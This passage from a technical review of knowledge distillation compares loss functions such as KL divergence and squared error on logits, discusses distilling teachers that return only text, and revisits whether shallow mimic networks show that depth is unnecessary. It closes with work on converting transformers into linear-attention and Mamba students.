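In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) found that squared error on logits outperformed KL divergence for image classification, which supports Ba and Caruana's approach. They also found that KL divergence at a low temperature reduced the harm from wrong labels, so the better choice may depend on how accurate the labels are.

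More recent work often keeps the softmax and adjusts its inputs. In *Adaptive Temperature Based on Logits Correlation in Knowledge Distillation*, Matsuyama, Anjum and colleagues (2025) standardise the logits for each image, which removes the shared constant and differences in scale, and then set the temperature from the largest logit. This improved accuracy for some teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but they ran each test only once. Suh and Jha, working with small classifiers for tabular data, use the 2015 recipe almost unchanged, adding KL divergence times T² to cross-entropy with the hard labels.

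Logit matching is harder for language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary is a class. In *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters to copy one with 1.5 billion. They compared Ba and Caruana's loss with a version that matches only the differences between logits, so the shared constant cancels. The scores below measure overlap with reference answers, averaged over five sets of instructions.

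| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 16.68 |
| Squared error on logits, all tokens equal | 8.63 |
| Squared error on logits, weighted by the student's probabilities | 20.39 |
| Logit differences, all tokens equal | 13.37 |
| Logit differences, weighted by the student's probabilities | 20.65 |
| Teacher | 22.99 |

With equal weights, the 2014 loss did far worse than KL divergence. Only 0.0023% of the teacher's probabilities were above 0.01, so equal weighting puts nearly all the weight on tokens that the teacher would almost never produce. Hinton and colleagues raised the same objection at a much smaller scale. Dropping the constant helped, but weighting the likely tokens more heavily helped much more. The equally weighted loss on logit differences, which pushes the student in the same direction as distillation at very high temperature, also did worse than KL divergence.

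However, weighting by the student's probabilities was unreliable. When Kim and colleagues trained a Gemma model on only 1,000 examples of school mathematics, it scored 0% with either logit loss under this weighting, compared with 24.0% with KL divergence. With the loss on logit differences, the model scored 25.8% when they used the teacher's probabilities for half of the weighting.

Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1.9 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 53.3 without a teacher, 55.3 with KL divergence and 44.6 with squared error. They kept at most 100 of the teacher's roughly 150,000 logits for each token, and their general formula compares probabilities, so this isn't a clean test of the 2014 loss. Temperatures of 5 and 10 helped less than temperatures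 of 2 or below.

Much of the current debate about distilling language models concerns the direction of the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution, p, and the student's, q. The usual forward form, Σ p log(p/q), penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under p. The reverse form, Σ q log(q/p), penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under p. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the forward form makes small students fit a long tail of improbable tokens that they lack the capacity to model.

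In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), reverse KL consistently gave better students at first, but their outputs were less varied, which hurt later reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In one case, reinforcement learning lowered the mathematics test score of a student trained with reverse KL from about 45% to 36%, but raised that of a student trained with forward KL from about 40% to 45%. The best loss for a finished student may therefore be a poor choice for one that will be trained further.

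### When the provider hides the logits

All these losses need the teacher's logits or probabilities, but companies that sell access to their models often return only text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the soft target then becomes a hard label for the token the teacher produced, so distillation becomes ordinary training on the teacher's text. *SODA* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for proprietary teachers.

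In principle, sampling the same prompt many times would recover the teacher's probabilities, because each token's frequency would approach its probability. But unlikely tokens would take far too long to appear. With logits of [10, 20, 30], the token with logit 20 would appear about once in 22,000 samples, and the token with logit 10 about once in 500 million.

Access to some of the teacher's probabilities is much better than access to none. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) lists approximations that use only the most likely tokens or log-probabilities supplied by the teacher. A log-probability is a logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so the student can learn the exact differences between the teacher's logits for the tokens that a provider reports.

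Matching probabilities token by token also requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes. Training on the teacher's text avoids this, but the text mixes the teacher's decisions with its style, and a small student has to learn both. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies another option, in which the student writes its own answers and these are judged using the teacher's text. The student then gets feedback on its own mistakes without access to the teacher's probabilities.

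## Do shallow mimic nets show that depth is unnecessary?

A deep network passes its input through several hidden layers, while a shallow one has only one. In 2014 deep networks were more accurate on speech and images, but it was unclear why. Ba and Caruana list several possible reasons: deep networks may have more parameters, may represent more complex functions with the same number, or may be better suited to existing training methods.

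Copying can help to separate these explanations. If a shallow network can closely copy a deep one of the same size, the deep network's function did not need depth. If the same shallow network then does worse when trained on labels, the obstacle is the training, because the network can represent the better function.

### The linear bottleneck

A shallow network needs a very wide hidden layer to have as many parameters as a deep one. With D input values and H hidden units, the weights into that layer form an H × D matrix W. Ba and Caruana found that training such large matrices took several weeks on a graphics processor, so they replaced W with a product UV, where U is H × k, V is k × D, and k is much smaller than D or H. The student's output changed from βf(Wx) to βf(UVx), where f is each hidden unit's nonlinear function and β holds the output weights.

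Factoring the weight matrix W into U and V is the same as inserting a layer of k linear units before the hidden layer, but it doesn't make the network deeper in any useful sense. There is no nonlinearity between V and U, so multiplying them back into a single matrix after training gives an ordinary shallow network with identical outputs. The bottleneck can only narrow the range of functions the network can represent.

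In the speech experiments, D was 1,845 and k was 250. For a network with 400,000 hidden units, W would have needed 738 million entries, while U and V together had about 100 million. The shallow students trained in 1 to 2 hours, compared with 8 to 12 hours for the deep networks.

### Speech: a shallow student level with a three-layer network

The speech data came from TIMIT, a set of recordings with 462 training speakers and 24 test speakers. The error rate below measures mistakes in recognising phones, the individual sounds of speech. The convolutional networks begin with a layer that applies the same small filters at many positions in the input.

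| Network | Trained on | Parameters | Phone error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Labels | 12M | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Labels | 180M | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers | Labels | 12M | 21.9% |
| Convolutional layer and three hidden layers | Labels | 13M | 19.5% |
| Teacher: nine convolutional networks | Labels | 125M | 18.5% |
| Shallow mimic, 8,000 units | Teacher's logits | 12M | 21.6% |
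| Shallow mimic, 400,000 units | Teacher's logits | 180M | 20.0% |

With labels, extra width didn't help. With the teacher's logits, the smaller shallow network drew level with the three-layer network, and the larger one came close to the single convolutional network. (The 12 million parameters of the smaller mimic are approximate. Its layer sizes imply about 4 million with the bottleneck and 16 million after multiplying it out.)

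Ba and Caruana had no unlabelled speech from the same source, so they reused the teacher's 1.1 million training inputs. This probably made the students less accurate, because a teacher may have overfitted its own training examples. But it also means that extra inputs can't explain the improvement. The teacher was trained only on those same examples, so a better training method might be able to produce an equally good shallow network without a teacher.

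Ba and Caruana also trained shallow students of two sizes on teachers of varying accuracy, and students of both sizes improved roughly in step with their teachers. If the students had been at the limit of what they could represent, the improvement should have levelled off.

### Images: a larger student that fell short

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Networks without convolution did badly on it at any depth, so the student kept one convolutional layer. This was followed by a pooling layer, which summarises the filters' responses over small areas, then the linear bottleneck and 30,000 hidden units. The transfer set was the 50,000 training images plus a million unlabelled images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from.

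The student's error was 14.2%, compared with 21.8% for the same architecture trained on labels. A single deep network had an error of 12.0%, and the teacher, an ensemble of four, had an error of 11.0%. Copying the teacher greatly reduced the student's error, but unlike in the speech experiment, some of the reduction may have come from the extra images.

The student was also much larger than the deep network. It had about 70 million parameters. The 2014 table lists only about 35,000 for the single deep network, but that can't be right, because the network has a fully connected layer of 1,000 units fed by 128 channels, which needs at least 128,000 weights. A follow-up paper from 2016 gives 2.1 million, which would make the student about 33 times as large. The evidence for shallow networks of equal size therefore comes only from the speech experiments.

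### Similar accuracy does not mean the same function

Even on speech, the comparison was uneven, because the shallow student learned from nine convolutional networks while the three-layer network learned from labels. A three-layer network with the same teacher might have beaten the student, but Ba and Caruana do not report that test. Their results show that a shallow network can be about as accurate as that particular three-layer network, and how the shallow network was trained doesn't matter for that claim. They don't show that depth is useless when both networks get the best available training.

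The student was also trained to copy the ensemble, not the network it was compared with. Even the 180-million-parameter student, which was larger than the whole ensemble, did not match the ensemble. The argument works only if the two networks compute the same function, but the experiment showed only that their error rates were similar. Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs.

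In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured agreement as the share of test inputs for which teacher and student choose the same class. On handwritten digits, with a large transfer set, agreement exceeded 99%. On CIFAR-100, with an ensemble of five networks as the teacher and one network of the same kind as the student, the best of many training recipes reached only 86%. Students of a different, independently trained teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well, so much of the agreement came from both models being right rather than from copying.

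In another test the student had the same architecture as its single teacher, so it could have copied the teacher perfectly, but agreement between them stayed below 80%. Adding generated images raised agreement but lowered accuracy, because the student had started out more accurate than its teacher.

Stanton and colleagues attribute the poor agreement mainly to optimisation. In a simplified experiment, a student with its teacher's architecture agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. They then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still settled on a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the blend, but agreement reached nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. This supports the view that a network can represent functions that ordinary training fails to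 find, but also shows why a student's good accuracy is weak evidence that it has copied its teacher faithfully.

Some of the benefit of copying may have little to do with what the teacher has learned. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared copying with a control that replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. In one test on small photographs, networks scored 64.0% without a teacher, at most 64.4% with copying, and 65.7% with the equal probabilities. Copying did bring these students closer to their teacher, but mostly on inputs that the teacher got wrong. Some of that imbalance is expected, because separately trained networks already tend to agree on easy inputs.

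Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found that the teacher's information matters much more when the student has less data than the teacher. On CIFAR-100, with a tenth of the teacher's images, copying the teacher raised accuracy by 25.5 points, while mixing uniform probabilities into the labels raised it by only 0.4. With all the images, the gains were 2.1 and 0.5 points. The predictions of students that improved more also matched their teachers' more closely, though never perfectly. The TIMIT students had the same inputs as their teacher, so the effect of the teacher's information is hardest to separate from the effect of softer labels in their case.

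The link between agreement and performance also varies by task. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied classifiers for jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Copying brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs tested and removed many more mistakes than it passed on. But a transformer with only 1,000 parameters ended up as far from its teacher as it did without copying, which suggests it was too small to benefit.

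### The 2016 reply: "Yes, they do"

Caruana returned to the question with a larger group in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to Be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras et al., 2016), whose abstract begins, "Yes, they do." The group repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a much better teacher, and this time limited the students to sizes comparable to single deep networks.

For the teacher, they trained 129 networks with eight convolutional layers each and combined 16 of them into an ensemble with 93.8% accuracy, up from 89% for the 2014 teacher. The best single network scored 92.8% with 5.3 million parameters. The students learned from the ensemble's average logits on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured versions of the training images. An automated search tuned the layer widths, learning rate and other settings for every type and size of student, to make poor tuning a less likely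 explanation for any failure.

The table gives test accuracy by number of parameters. The last column is for networks of the same type trained on labels.

| Student | 1M | 10M | 31.6M | 10M, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% | – |
| Two hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% | – |
| Five hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% | – |
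| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% | 84.6% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| Three convolutional layers | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 91.2% |
| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

Convolution made the largest difference. Without it, a second hidden layer helped somewhat, but five layers did worse than two at the larger sizes. Among the convolutional students, depth helped more than size. A student with two convolutional layers and 1 million parameters slightly outperformed a student with one convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters.

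Copying helped at every depth, but it helped the shallowest networks most, adding 2.7 points with one convolutional layer and 0.8 with four. The students also needed less depth than the teacher. Those with four convolutional layers came within 0.2 points of the best eight-layer network, though they had about twice as many parameters.

Urban and colleagues trained the students without dropout, which switches off random units during training, or weight decay, which penalises large weights. Both are standard defences against overfitting, but in preliminary tests they lowered the students' accuracy by several points. This fits the idea that a teacher's outputs already act as regularisation, so adding more lowers accuracy.

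Requiring equal parameter counts is a demanding test for networks without convolution. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, which it reuses at all 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image. A fully connected layer would need about 3.1 million weights, most of them zero, to compute the same 1,024 values. The very low scores without convolution therefore show that these networks use parameters inefficiently on images, but not that larger ones would be unable to compute the function.

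One accurate shallow student proves that such a network exists, but a failed attempt may only mean that the training was not good enough, as Urban and colleagues acknowledge. Their careful tuning makes this explanation less likely. Still, some students could not match a teacher with the same architecture, which shows that ordinary training can miss a solution that is known to exist.

### What theory adds

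In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped response to their input, can approximate any decision boundary if the layer is large enough. Depth is therefore unnecessary if width is unlimited. But the theorem doesn't limit how many units are needed or guarantee that training will find the right weights, so it doesn't settle whether depth is necessary in practice for speech or images.

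Later proofs show that for some functions, the width needed grows exponentially. A simple example is the tent function on the interval from 0 to 1, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

t(x) = 2x if x ≤ ½, and 2 − 2x otherwise

Two rectified linear units, which output max(0, input), can compute the function t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½). Applying t to its own output gives two peaks, applying it again gives four, and after n applications the graph has 2ⁿ straight pieces. A deep network can do this with n layers of two units each. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit can add at most one bend, so the network needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 units. For n = 20, the deep network uses 40 units and the shallow one needs more than a million.

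Few practical tasks resemble a sawtooth function with half a million peaks. Urban and colleagues mention two 2016 papers that suggest an exponential advantage for depth, but say it is unclear whether this applies to real data such as TIMIT and CIFAR or only to pathological problems. The copying experiments are useful because they test how much depth the functions learned from real data need.

### Copying transformers into other architectures

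Researchers have recently used student models to test whether transformers need attention, the mechanism that lets them consult every earlier token in a text. The students keep the teacher's number of layers and most of its weights, so these experiments don't test whether depth is necessary.

Ordinary attention compares the current token's query q with the key k_i of each earlier token, and weights that token's value v_i in proportion to exp(q·k_i). The model must store every key and value, so memory grows with the length of the text. Linear attention replaces exp(q·k_i) with φ(q)·φ(k_i), where φ is a chosen or learned function. The model can then add each v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ to a running matrix of fixed size and discard the token. This saves memory, but a fixed-size summary can't retain every detail of an arbitrarily long text.

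Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, converted a transformer with a billion parameters into a student with no ordinary attention, based on the Mamba architecture. Copying the transformer directly into Mamba failed, giving a perplexity above 100 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Instead, they first trained linear attention layers to match the teacher's layers, then used these to initialise the Mamba layers and trained the student on real text. The student reached a perplexity of 14.01, against 13.86 for the teacher.

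Despite the near-match in perplexity, the student fell further behind the teacher on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scoring 32.7% against 42.1%. In this test, the last word has usually appeared earlier in the passage. The perplexity comparison is also somewhat favourable to the student, because the student had trained on text from the same collection as the test text. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that a retained score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation.

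Much of the difficulty in these conversions comes from training. *Taylor-Calibrate* (Song, Athiwaratkun and Xu, 2026) used statistics from the teacher's attention to set the new layers' starting weights. Its students reached the same level of recovery with 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer training tokens than students converted by copying the teacher's weights. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) compared two replacements for attention, using the same teacher, data and training recipe for both. The 2014 speech comparison lacked this kind of control.

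Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, converted a teacher transformer, Qwen3-4B, into a student by replacing 27 of its 36 attention layers. An earlier student converted from the same teacher scored 58% on finding facts hidden in long texts, where the teacher scored nearly 100%, and 6.4% on mathematics, where the teacher scored 58.5%. Raje and colleagues attribute such failures to small errors that build up as the student writes. A student trained only on existing text has never had to recover from its own mistakes.

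They therefore had the student write its own answers and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. The new student matched the teacher on retrieval. On mathematics, it scored 67.6% and the teacher scored 81.1% when both could reason at length before answering. In a controlled comparison on a hard mathematics competition, the student scored 33.3% after training on its own answers and 17.5% after the same amount of training on the teacher's answers. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the training.
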